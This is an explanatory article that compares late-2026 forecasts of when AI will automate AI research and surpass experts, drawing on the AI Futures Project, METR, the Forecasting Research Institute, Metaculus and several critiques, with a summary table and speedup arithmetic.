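The February date deserves the least weight. Lifland and colleagues got it by discarding every run of their model that didn't match METR's estimate. Such a speedup was very unlikely in the model, so the remaining runs probably had settings that also favour fast progress later. If METR's estimate is too high, this method magnifies the error. The other rows aren't fully independent, because several use reports or ratings from inside Anthropic.

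The group also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028. That ability is much closer to human-level autonomous AI as defined here, and the forecast drew stronger objections. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR measured progress towards automating AI research. METR's report gives no evidence about whether an AI that could do that research would soon master everything else, which people who expect a long wait usually doubt.

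ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, shows how much this doubt can matter. His model is based on the group's, but separates two kinds of research judgment. One is knowing which gains from small experiments will survive at full scale, which companies can check fairly quickly. The other is knowing whether a better test score means a more useful model. If both improve at the rate the group assumes, AI outperforms top experts in June 2027. If the second improves one-sixth as fast, the date is February 2029.

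In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the group's revision but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

### Slower forecasts

Larger panels gave later dates, but they did so before METR published. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) when AI would be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Those dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which the panel thought 80 per cent likely.

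In late July 2026, users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expected "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. The weaker milestone requires passing a set of tests that includes conversation, mathematics and a video game. The stronger one also requires using a robot to assemble a model car.

In a 2025 METR pilot study, experts gave a 20 per cent chance that AI progress would speed up threefold by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8 per cent. A doubling at one company by October 2026 makes both estimates look low, though it doesn't show that they were wrong.

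| Forecast | Made in | Milestone | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April to May 2026 | Better than the 90th-percentile professional at non-physical work | 2050 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | General AI, including robotics | October 2032 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 |
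| Lifland | August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually all mental work | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| ronbodkin | November 2026 | The same | February 2029 |

### Why the dates are so far apart

Forecast dates differ partly because forecasters define the milestone differently. On Metaculus, the forecast date for the stronger milestone is more than four years later than for the weaker one. But definitions can't explain the two-decade gap between the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and the AI Futures Project. Both asked about nearly all mental work, and the AI Futures Project's standard is, if anything, higher.

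A larger part of that gap comes from beliefs about how far AI still has to go. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks make this distance look much too short. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at just under half of its research tasks that take people two to four hours, and at 35 per cent of those that take four to eight hours. If the 50 per cent horizon on OpenAI's real work is about three hours, it is at least 2.4 doublings shorter than the horizon METR measured on its own tasks in the spring. That is a lag of about ten months if horizons double every four months.

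A fixed gap of ten months would hardly affect a forecast for 2050. Naam thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80 per cent success rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. A growing gap would be a bigger problem for the early dates. However, OpenAI's success rate on the four-to-eight-hour tasks has risen from only 13 per cent in March, so agents are improving quickly on some longer real tasks too.

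Whether the speedup keeps growing can matter even more than how far away the forecast date is. Suppose the experts' 24-year wait until 2050 assumed the old pace throughout. At a constant 2 times that pace, the wait would shrink to 12 years. If the pace started at 2 times and doubled every year, the wait would shrink to 3.2 years, but the pace would have to reach almost 19 times the old rate. Some of the experts presumably expected a speedup already, in which case this calculation counts part of it twice.

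In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes METR's findings as strong evidence that fully automated AI research is closer than he had believed, and as moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Progress has roughly doubled without running into a shortage of computing power. He thinks this rules out the most pessimistic views about that limit, though a shortage could still slow progress later.

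Tadepalli is less convinced that AI labour caused the speedup, and thinks extra experimental compute was a likely cause. If he is right, the faster pace still makes the forecast date earlier, but it is weaker evidence that progress will compound, because better models don't produce more chips by themselves.

The duration of any compounding in the pace of progress matters most to people who think human-level autonomous AI still requires a lot of progress. Suppose the pace starts at twice the old rate, doubles over one year to four times the old rate, and then stays there. Progress that would have taken six years at the old rate then takes 1.8 years, compared with 1.6 if the pace keeps doubling every year. Progress that would have taken 24 years takes 6.3 years instead of 3.2.
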